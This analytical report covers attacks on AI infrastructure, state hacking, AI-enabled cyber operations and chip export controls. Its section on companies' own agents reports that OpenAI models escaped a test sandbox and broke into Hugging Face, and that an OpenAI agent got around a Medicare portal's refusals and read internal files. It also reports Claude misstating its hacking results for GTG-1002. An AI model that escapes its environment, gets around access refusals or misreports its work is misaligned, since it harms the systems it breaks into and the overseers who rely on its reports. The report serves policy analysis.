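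Amazon was slow to say who or what had damaged its data centers. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reports that the company, when asked whether Iran was responsible, only referred to its notices. About a day and a half after the first impact, AWS confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE facilities directly and that another had struck near a building in Bahrain, damaging it. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

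AWS had designed S3, its main storage service, to survive losing one zone, and S3 continued to work normally after the first UAE zone failed. Once the second zone was also lost, many attempts to store or retrieve files failed. Customers could no longer start new virtual servers anywhere in the UAE region, and the main database service was unreliable. Kahn reports that the failures affected banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region.

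AWS's forecasts proved too optimistic. On 1 March it expected repairs to take several hours, and on 2 March at least a day. On 30 April it said restoring normal operations in either region would take several months. On 15 September it announced that it could not recover anything stored only in the first UAE zone or only in Bahrain. By then it also listed the third UAE zone, which had worked normally in March, as affected. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* adds that AWS did not expect more news about Bahrain until early 2027.

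The Bahrain region failed in stages. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* describes a second disruption there later in March. The networking company Alkira's customer notice, *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), records trouble in a second zone by 24 March, though AWS dates the outage of the whole region to April. On 1 April Iran struck an AWS facility in Bahrain, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain, causes temporary disruption* (2026), and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at the site.

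### How customers moved their work

AWS at first sent traffic to the undamaged zones and told customers to start replacement servers there. So many customers did this that some had trouble getting the machines they wanted. When the second UAE zone failed, AWS told customers to restore their backups in another region, preferably in Europe. It also changed its software so that storage could work with the remaining equipment.

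How well companies could move their services depended on preparation. *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), a log from the software company Kong, reports that Kong tried to move its services to other zones in Bahrain but stalled because essential AWS services there were not responding. On 2 March Kong set up a read-only version that let customers download their settings but not change them.

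Companies that waited to leave had fewer options. After AWS's whole Bahrain region failed, the database company MongoDB told customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that they could no longer move or restore their work there, and that data held only in Bahrain could not be recovered. AWS says most of its customers in Bahrain had left in time.

### Iran's stated aims and the question of military use

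Iran gave several reasons for the attacks. Its Fars news agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site in March "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. That explanation is odd, because a drone strike is a poor way to learn what a data centre does.

China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in April the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which runs Iran's missile force, described the attack as revenge for assassinations and called American and Israeli technology companies "espionage" firms. According to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, the IRGC also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but nobody has verified that claim.

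In July, the IRGC gave another reason for attacking the Bahrain site, which it claimed to have destroyed with cruise missiles. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reports that the IRGC was responding to American air strikes on Darkhovin, a nuclear power station under construction. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the IRGC called the target Amazon's central data infrastructure. But Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had been offline since April, when the IRGC had already claimed to have destroyed the facility. Another attack could have punished Amazon or made a show of retaliation, but could not have interrupted much computing.

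The American military uses AWS. Kahn reports that it ran Anthropic's Claude there for some intelligence work, and that several news organisations described it using Claude to identify targets during the strikes on Iran. Nobody has shown that any of this work ran in the buildings Iran hit. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim, and *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. The military could have run its systems in another region or kept copies elsewhere.

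### Whether AI infrastructure is easy to disable

The buildings were easy to damage. A few drones knocked out AWS zones in two countries within a day, and AWS never recovered some of what those zones held. Data centres are large and hard to hide, and their fences, guards and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles, according to WTOP News. An attacker may not need to hit the computers. Sam Winter-Levy, quoted by Kahn, says that knocking out some of the cooling equipment can take a site fully offline.

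Amazon designed its safeguards on the assumption that zones would usually fail one at a time. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of a long failure in any year, and the failures were independent, a region would lose two or more zones in the same year about once in 3,400 years. But an enemy with enough drones could attack all three in one night, more easily because the zones are close together. Copies in another country give much better protection.

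The attacks did little harm to AWS as a whole. WTOP News contrasts the local disruption in March with earlier AWS software faults that caused outages around the world. Someone who wanted to damage AWS everywhere might therefore achieve more by corrupting its software than by bombing its buildings. Customers also had weeks to leave Bahrain after the first attack, so most had left before the later ones.

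Iran's nuclear sites and Amazon's data centres could not be moved, but some of their contents could. Bombs closed Iran's enrichment plants but left it unclear what had happened to the uranium, and the loss of Amazon's Bahrain region did little harm to companies that had already copied their data elsewhere. A finished AI model is even easier to move, since its owner can keep copies in many places. An attack on a data centre would do the most damage while the model was still in training.

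However, commercial cloud sites are a poor guide to how AI training would fare. A bank's website can run on ordinary servers in another region, but training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips with very fast connections between them. A developer that lost such a site could return to a saved version of the model but might have nowhere to continue training it, so frontier training may be more fragile than the services Iran disrupted. But the Gulf sites were within easy range of Iranian drones, while drones launched from China could not reach a data centre in Texas. China would have to use long-range missiles or saboteurs, and risk war with a nuclear power.

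The attacks have already led the UAE to reconsider the design of Stargate, a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus for which OpenAI is a partner. BOL News' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* reports that the UAE may spread the facilities across the country, put some underground, and protect them with blast-resistant concrete and interceptors. Iran made similar choices for its centrifuges. Servers are harder to bury than centrifuges because they run hot, and their cooling equipment would still have to reach the surface. But if the UAE goes ahead, AI projects will become harder to sabotage, which would weaken MAIM.

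### Whether sabotage replaces war or leads to it

According to Sanger, one American aim in building Stuxnet was to persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites for another fifteen years, so covert attacks may well have replaced open ones for a time. Iran responded to Stuxnet and the explosions at Natanz by hacking companies, enriching more uranium and restricting inspectors, but it did not start a war. This part of the record fits CNAS's view that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

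Yet sabotage also helped lead to the bombing. Iran responded to it by enriching uranium to 60% and letting inspectors see less, which gave Israel and the United States stronger reasons to fear that Iran would build a nuclear weapon. Covert action was also part of the open attack in June 2025, when Israeli agents hit Iran's air defences with drones they had smuggled into the country.

The order of events does not prove that sabotage led to war. Israel and Iran had already fired missiles at each other in 2024, and Israel had since weakened both Iran's air defences and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to deter an attack. Bombing Iran had become much less dangerous, which explains the timing of the 2025 attack better than the failure of sabotage does. Sabotage had already been failing to stop the nuclear programme for years.

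Iran also had no nuclear weapons, while both of its attackers did. The attackers could move from malware to bombs without risking their own destruction, and they had a reason to do so before Iran acquired a deterrent. The same step would be far more dangerous for the United States and China to take against each other, so they might keep using sabotage instead of war for longer. But if either believed the other was about to make its nuclear forces useless, it too might attack while it still could.

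A target without nuclear weapons can still retaliate and do considerable harm. Iran could not bomb Virginia or California, so it attacked an American company's buildings in Bahrain and the UAE, although neither country controlled American or Israeli policy. A government considering an attack on a rival's AI projects would have to treat its own companies' foreign data centres, and the countries that host them, as likely targets of retaliation.

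## Hacking by AI agents and the problem of attribution

Iran claimed several of its attacks on Amazon's buildings, but hackers usually try to stay hidden. A victim may not know for years that anyone has broken in, and may never be sure who did. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, make hacking harder to detect and attribute. They let a state hack more targets with fewer people, and in 2026 some of them broke into outside systems without being told to.

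### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is the name Microsoft gave in 2023 to a group of hackers who, according to the US government, work for the Chinese state. In February 2024 American agencies announced that the group had broken into organisations that provide communications, energy, transport and water. TSA (2024), the US transport security agency, said the evidence strongly suggested that China was preparing destructive attacks that would endanger people's physical safety. The hackers had gone unnoticed in some networks for more than five years, according to OODA Loop's *US Says China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers ‘Pre-Positioning’ for Cyberattacks Against Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

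SoS-VO's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* quotes the agencies as saying that the group's targets and behaviour did not fit espionage. They judged with high confidence that it was working its way towards the equipment that controls physical machinery. Some of the victims were on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan.

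Such access could help China in a war, deter the United States from entering one, or put pressure on it in peacetime. American intelligence agencies combined the first two in a 2024 assessment quoted by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They wrote that a strike on infrastructure would aim to deter American military action by hampering decisions, causing panic and interfering with troop deployments. A fact sheet on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website mentions "increased geopolitical tensions" as well as military conflict, which is consistent with coercion in peacetime.

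The group concealed its access for five years, which points mainly to preparation for war, since access cannot deter or coerce a victim who does not know about it. Once the United States exposed the group, the access could work as a threat, but defenders could also start removing it. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made ambiguous remarks at a private meeting in Geneva, which the Americans present took as linking the intrusions to US support for Taiwan. If the Americans understood correctly, China was using the operation partly for coercion, though it had probably built it for another purpose. China publicly denies any connection with the group.

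### Two theories of cyber conflict

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that deterrence is the wrong way to think about most hacking. Networks are always connected and always have flaws, so a state can keep taking things from its rivals without threatening or fighting them. Each theft or foothold is small, but over years they can shift the balance of power. They argue that a state that waits to be attacked and then retaliates will steadily lose ground, so it should keep fixing its own weaknesses and disrupt its rivals' operations early. US Cyber Command adopted a similar policy, "persistent engagement", in 2018.

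Critics of that policy feared that constant hacking would escalate. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan explain why it seldom does. A state that wants to retaliate may have no way into the right network, since access can take months or years to prepare. The effects of a cyberattack are uncertain and often limited. Using a hacking tool can also reveal it to the enemy, who then fixes the flaw it exploits. Hacking rarely does enough harm to make a military response seem worthwhile.

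Both works predict much hacking and little war, but the first emphasizes what a state can gain through years of small intrusions, and the second how little a single cyberattack can achieve. Volt Typhoon fits parts of both. The group gained access slowly, as the first predicts, and Washington's public response was mainly warnings, repairs and an operation to remove the group's software from hacked routers. Iran likewise responded to Stuxnet by hacking companies. But such cases are a poor guide to how Washington would react if someone cut off water and power in American cities during a confrontation over Taiwan.

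### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. It called the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Over ten days it banned the accounts and alerted victims and authorities.

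Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a task that needed only two to ten minutes of the human operator's time. This percentage measures effort, though, and people still made the decisions that matter for blame. They chose the targets, approved each break-in and decided what to steal.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

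Outside researchers doubted Anthropic's account. The company did not publish its evidence for blaming China, or the technical traces that other companies would need to look for the same intruders. Ars Technica reported in November 2025 that some security specialists did not believe hackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI to defenders and recommends in the report that they use more of it. The attribution may still be right. A company can see how its customers use their accounts, which gives it evidence that victims lack, but others can't check that evidence unless the company shares it.

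That evidence existed only because the hackers used an American company's service. If they had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no AI company would have had a record of what they asked it to do. Investigators also often recognise a group by the tools it has built, but these hackers relied mostly on standard security software that anyone can obtain. For both reasons, similar campaigns will probably become harder to trace, and they may also become common. Anthropic gave labels to 37 actors in its misuse report of September 2026, though the labels alone do not show how many work for governments.

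### How fast the ability is growing

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the longest hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own 80% of the time, based on how long each task would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, could complete tasks that would take an expert about 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly sixfold growth each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The institute does not yet know whether they mark a faster trend or a single jump.

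The test has few tasks that are still hard for the newest models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the models complete nearly all of those. The institute also limits how much text a model can process on each task, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a task length. The limit makes the figures understate what the models can do. But experts have timed only a few of the longest tasks, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

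AISI also runs longer tests in which a model attacks a simulated company network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of these, a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second test, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10. The attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody defends it. A real target may have defenders who notice the first few steps, so the results do not show how often the models would succeed in real attacks.

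This progress weakens some of Borghard and Lonergan's reasons for expecting little escalation. If AI can find a way into a network within hours, a government will more often have the means to retaliate when it wants to. It will also worry less about revealing a tool it can quickly replace. But it will still want to know what an attack will do before ordering one, and a system that invents results, as Claude did for GTG-1002, is badly suited to a carefully limited reprisal.

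AI's hacking abilities can also help defenders. In October 2026 Australia took down and urgently patched several government websites after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said the time attackers take to exploit a flaw after its discovery has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports his remark but does not give his source for the figures.

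### Break-ins by companies' own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. By the time OpenAI realised its own technology was responsible, the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. The two companies first spoke about the attack on or around 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly the next day. OpenAI said Reuters had made several errors but did not identify them.

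OpenAI then searched its records of billions of past training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. It found that in June an agent had broken into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent had been researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to a Medicare portal that publishes statistics. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusals.

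Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The government judged the agent's visits to three other Australian websites to be normal use of public information.

Emails tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes, show how slowly the news travelled.

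| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
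| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the incident to notify anyone in Australia, and then wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public. The email went unseen for almost 36 hours. If Burke is right, that is more than three times as long as attackers now need to exploit a flaw. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the break-in when they met.

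Australia also failed to notice the intrusion, and Albanese said investigators would look into that failure. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the intrusion as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI may not be the only developer with this problem. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life reports in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May.

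Nobody has faced legal penalties for the Medicare break-in. Australia's federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. OpenAI expressed regret, saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". It also paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack.

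On 10 November the Australian government responded by accepting all 18 recommendations of a review, which it has not published in full. It plans to create an AI safety regulator and a duty to report incidents quickly, and will consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such break-ins. According to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report them.

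### How a rival might have read the Medicare break-in

Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI had already explained the break-in by the time Australian leaders heard about it. Those leaders could call the impact minor. Suppose instead that the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server on 19 June, and that Chinese investigators had discovered the break-in themselves a week later.

Investigators would have traced the intrusion to an American company and found that the intruder had kept trying after the server refused it, read internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had deleted anything or kept a way back in, but the investigators might not have believed this, since Volt Typhoon also did no visible damage for years. American agencies judged that group's purpose from its targets and behaviour. Investigators who judged an intrusion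 into a statistics website the same way would probably have suspected espionage, which states tolerate. They would have been much more likely to suspect sabotage if the agent had entered an electricity company's network while searching for an answer.

The method assumes that an intruder's behaviour reflects somebody's plan. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert writes that the Australian case was the first to raise the prospect of AI systems causing hostile acts without a political decision. Both theories of cyber conflict also depend on governments making decisions. States may learn through long experience which intrusions their rivals will tolerate, but an agent looking for health statistics has no reason to observe those limits.

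If China had complained in late June, the US government would have truthfully denied any involvement, but guilty governments deny involvement too, as Pakistan did at Kargil. The best evidence of innocence would have been OpenAI's records of what it had asked the agent to do, but OpenAI may not have found them until August. Until then, no US official could have given China an accurate explanation, even through an incident channel like the one the two governments announced in September. Handing over the records would also have shown a rival how an unreleased American system worked.

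Real accidents also give governments a better excuse for deliberate attacks. A state could order an intrusion and, if caught, blame a badly supervised agent at one of its companies. This excuse becomes more plausible the more often agents actually misbehave. The victim would then have to decide whether to punish the government, as India had to after militant attacks.

### The attribution sum

Suppose that an intrusion gains 10, in the same arbitrary units as before, and that punishment costs the intruder 50. If the chance of identification is *q*, and the victim punishes every intruder it identifies, the intrusion is worth

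10 − (50 × *q*)

on average. This is positive only if *q* is below 20%.

| Chance of identification | Expected punishment | Average result for the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | −35 |
| 50% | 25 | −15 |
| 20% | 10 | 0 |
| 15% | 7.5 | +2.5 |

AI could make intruders harder to identify. Hackers who use common tools and run their own models leave fewer clues, and investigators may have to consider whether an agent acted without orders. But investigators can also use AI to search their networks for intruders.

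The victim has to notice the intrusion, trace it and then decide to punish it. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 60% and 30%, the combined chance of punishment is only about 14%, and the attacker can expect to gain from the intrusion. Raising either the chance of tracing it from 60% to 90% or the chance of deciding to punish it from 30% to 45% would bring the total to about 22%, just enough to deter the attacker.

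When victims know the most about who attacked them, unwillingness to punish the attacker seems to be a larger problem than attribution. American agencies have attributed Volt Typhoon to China with great confidence. If an attacker has a 90% chance of being identified, deterring an attack that would gain it 10 units requires a punishment of more than 11 units, and public warnings may harm China less than that. In the Medicare case, OpenAI identified itself and faced no legal penalty.

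Hacking many targets at once also changes the result. If GTG-1002's "handful" of successes means five, each worth 10 to the attacker, the campaign gained 50. A single punishment of 50, with a 90% chance of identification, would take away 45 on average, leaving the attacker with a gain of 5. To deter such a campaign, the victims would have to punish it more severely than a single break-in or stop more of the attempts from succeeding, which they can do without identifying the attacker.

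The comparison of gain against punishment does not apply directly to an accident, since nobody weighs up the gain beforehand. The threat of punishment can still affect how carefully a company supervises its agents, provided the victim is able to punish the company. Australia can regulate OpenAI because OpenAI does business there. China has much less leverage because OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, so Beijing might direct its anger at the US government.

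Penalties can also discourage companies from reporting break-ins. Suppose outsiders discover 15% of unreported break-ins, and the fine is 50 whether or not the company reports. A company that stays silent would then pay 7.5 on average, while one that reports would pay 50. If companies that reported promptly paid only 5, reporting would be cheaper. Australia seems to be moving this way, since HeadTopics reports that companies that come forward in time can expect some protection. But a fine of 5 would give companies little reason to prevent break-ins. Under the proposed offence of failing to take reasonable steps, the government could punish a careless company severely and still be lenient with a careful one that reported an accident.

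## Economic pressure through chips and rare earths

Unlike most state hacking, export controls are public. When the United States stops selling AI chips to China, or China stops selling the metals used to make chips and motors, the target knows whom to retaliate against. The two countries have used such controls against each other several times since 2022. In autumn 2025 both suspended their most sweeping measures under a truce that now runs to 10 January 2027.

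### Where the leverage comes from

The 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how states can exert pressure through economic dependence, which people had long hoped would prevent war. Farrell and Newman observed that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut rivals off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use. A large market share isn't enough without laws and agencies that let the state use the hub.

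American power over AI chips comes from design and tools. Nvidia designs the leading chips, and other American companies supply most chip design software and make essential factory equipment. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from American companies and the Dutch company ASML. The US government claims legal authority over many foreign goods made with American technology, so it can forbid a factory in Taiwan from supplying a customer in China.

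China's power over rare earths comes mainly from refining them. Rare earths are metals that are fairly common in the ground but difficult and polluting to separate. According to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and refined 91%. Its share of finished magnets was even higher. These magnets go into car motors, missiles, hard disks, cooling fans and chipmaking machines. China also produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which some chips contain.

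The value of the trade is a poor guide to the harm of losing it. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, while Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of data-centre products in a single quarter of 2026. China can do visible damage quickly, because a car factory needs new magnets every week. A Chinese company that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years, so American controls mostly slow down what Chinese companies can build later.

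### The moves since 2022

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | |
| October 2023 | Extends the rule to chips Nvidia had redesigned to comply | |
| December 2024 | Restricts fast memory chips and more equipment | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs; requires licences for Nvidia's H20 chip | Requires licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them |
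| May–July 2025 | Restricts chip-design software, then lifts the restriction and lets H20 sales resume | Promises faster rare-earth licences |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies | Adds five rare earths and claims control over foreign goods containing Chinese ones |
| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiaries rule for a year | Suspends the October controls and the 2024 minerals ban for a year |
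| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case sales of the more powerful H200 | |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres | Extends both suspensions, each by two months |

The first American export rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then sold China versions of its best chips with the same computing power but slower data exchange. After the United States restricted those too in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has fast memory, so it is more useful for running finished models than for training new ones.

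China's controls of April 2025 had effects within weeks. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. The price of dysprosium, a rare earth that helps magnets withstand heat, roughly tripled in Europe. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan. Washington then restricted the software that Chinese companies use to design chips. In June negotiators in London agreed to relax both sets of controls, and magnet exports recovered over the summer. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the decision to let H20 sales resume was part of the deal on magnets.

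The October measures went much further. China claimed the right to require licenses for foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, and said it would review uses in advanced chips and military AI case by case. The United States had long made similar claims over foreign goods containing its technology. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but he and Xi Jinping agreed on the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

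The truce left earlier restrictions in place. Companies still need licences for the rare earths that China listed in April 2025, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China still bans dual-use exports to American military users. Magnet exports had recovered in 2025, but *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that in November 2026 rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war.

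### The H200 and rented chips

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip suited to training as well as running AI models, to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half the quantity Nvidia sold for use in the United States, and independent US laboratories had to test the chips. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, passed through the United States on the way to China, and the US government charged a 25% tariff when they entered.

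Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing then restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, while several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China that month without explaining why.

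Chinese companies have other ways to get computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that 24% of China's AI computing comes from chips rented abroad and another 22% from smuggled Nvidia chips, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports. The second figure is especially uncertain because smugglers don't report their sales. But a study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

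A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the renting of chips by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the limit to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. By comparison, DeepSeek said it had used 2,048 slightly weaker chips to train its V3 model in 2024. Data centres that share work count together towards the limit, but a company might still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites and use them to serve customers, though not for one large training run.

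National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters are also expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. American officials can therefore learn who is renting computing power and where, so the rule adds some of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect to the chokepoint effect.

Some businesses went further than the rule required. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Nvidia distributors refused to supply anyone who rented any computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Moonshot abandoned a $150 million lease in Indonesia, and its competitor Zhipu may have to delay its next model by several months. If enforcement cut off half of China's rented computing and half of its smuggled chips, the country would lose about 23% of its AI computing, based on Institute for Progress figures.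 A loss of that size would hurt Chinese laboratories, but they could keep working.

The controls also burden America's partners. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for some Israeli chip designers, and the rule requires new licences for chips going to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries. Repeated use of such controls gives other countries more reason to look for suppliers that the United States cannot restrict.

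### Why the truce has held

The truce could reflect mutual deterrence, a bargain over other matters, or each side's attempt to gain time to end its dependence. The events of 2025 best support the deterrence explanation. Twice within six months, each government hurt the other or showed that it could, and then both pulled back. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China's controls helped pressure Washington to back down. Each side seems to have avoided the largest steps since then. Trump put off tougher chip limits before he met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to American media reports cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero advises Beijing not to reimpose its rare-earth controls, a step that would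 end the truce.

Yet the United States issued its rule on rented chips only days before the Shenzhen meeting. China called the rule a breach of the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it still extended its suspension of the minerals ban. If China's rare earths deter Washington, they deter only stronger measures than this one. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next chip controls go further. Another analyst, quoted by CNA, expects that a bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment would cross China's red line.

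Divisions in Washington make that threshold harder to defend. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced the rule, but its announcement attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). CNA reports that the treasury secretary had complained about delays at Commerce. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". A threat meant for the president may not restrain an official or a legislator who wants tighter controls.

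Some evidence also points to a wider bargain. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of the September summit in Washington, including a $30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction, an extension of the truce, and an AI dialogue. China has bought soybeans and ordered Boeing aircraft. Both leaders had domestic reasons to avoid a fight, since Trump faced midterm elections and Xi faces a party congress in 2027. But apart from soybeans, China has made only a fraction of the farm purchases it promised, and the United States has not ended the truce over the shortfall. The purchases may make the truce easier to justify to voters without being the reason it lasts.

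Beijing's treatment of the H200 is the best evidence that it is using the truce to end its dependence on American chips. Chinese companies were short of computing power, and Washington was willing to sell them the H200, but Beijing kept most of the chips out to protect demand for Chinese ones. A government mainly interested in a good bargain would have let them in. The United States has likewise been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

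These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different outcomes. A truce based on deterrence should weaken once either side can do without the other's goods, while one based on a bargain over soybeans and tariffs should survive that change. Both governments are acting as though they expect to need the leverage later. Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods the day after China extended the minerals suspension, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China has been adding legal powers. *China-Risiko* (2026), an article on a German investment site, reports an American warning about six Chinese decrees, one of which bans companies from complying with foreign laws that Beijing considers improper.

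### How substitutes weaken a threat

An embargo does less harm each year as the target finds other suppliers. Suppose a complete cut-off costs the target 100 in the first year, in arbitrary units, and the target replaces a fifth of its original dependence each year. The total cost is 100 + 80 + 60 + 40 + 20 = 300. If the supplier waits two years before the cut-off and the target still replaces a fifth each year, the total falls to 60 + 40 + 20 = 120. The table compares this with a target that replaces only a tenth each year.

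| Years before the cut-off | Total cost if the target replaces a fifth a year | Total cost if it replaces a tenth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 550 |
| 2 | 120 | 360 |
| 4 | 20 | 210 |

A supplier that sees its leverage shrinking has a reason to use it early, but using it, or even threatening to, also encourages the target to develop alternative supplies faster. China's 2025 export controls on rare earths showed that its threat was real and made it easier for American officials to justify paying for mines and refineries that could not compete on price.

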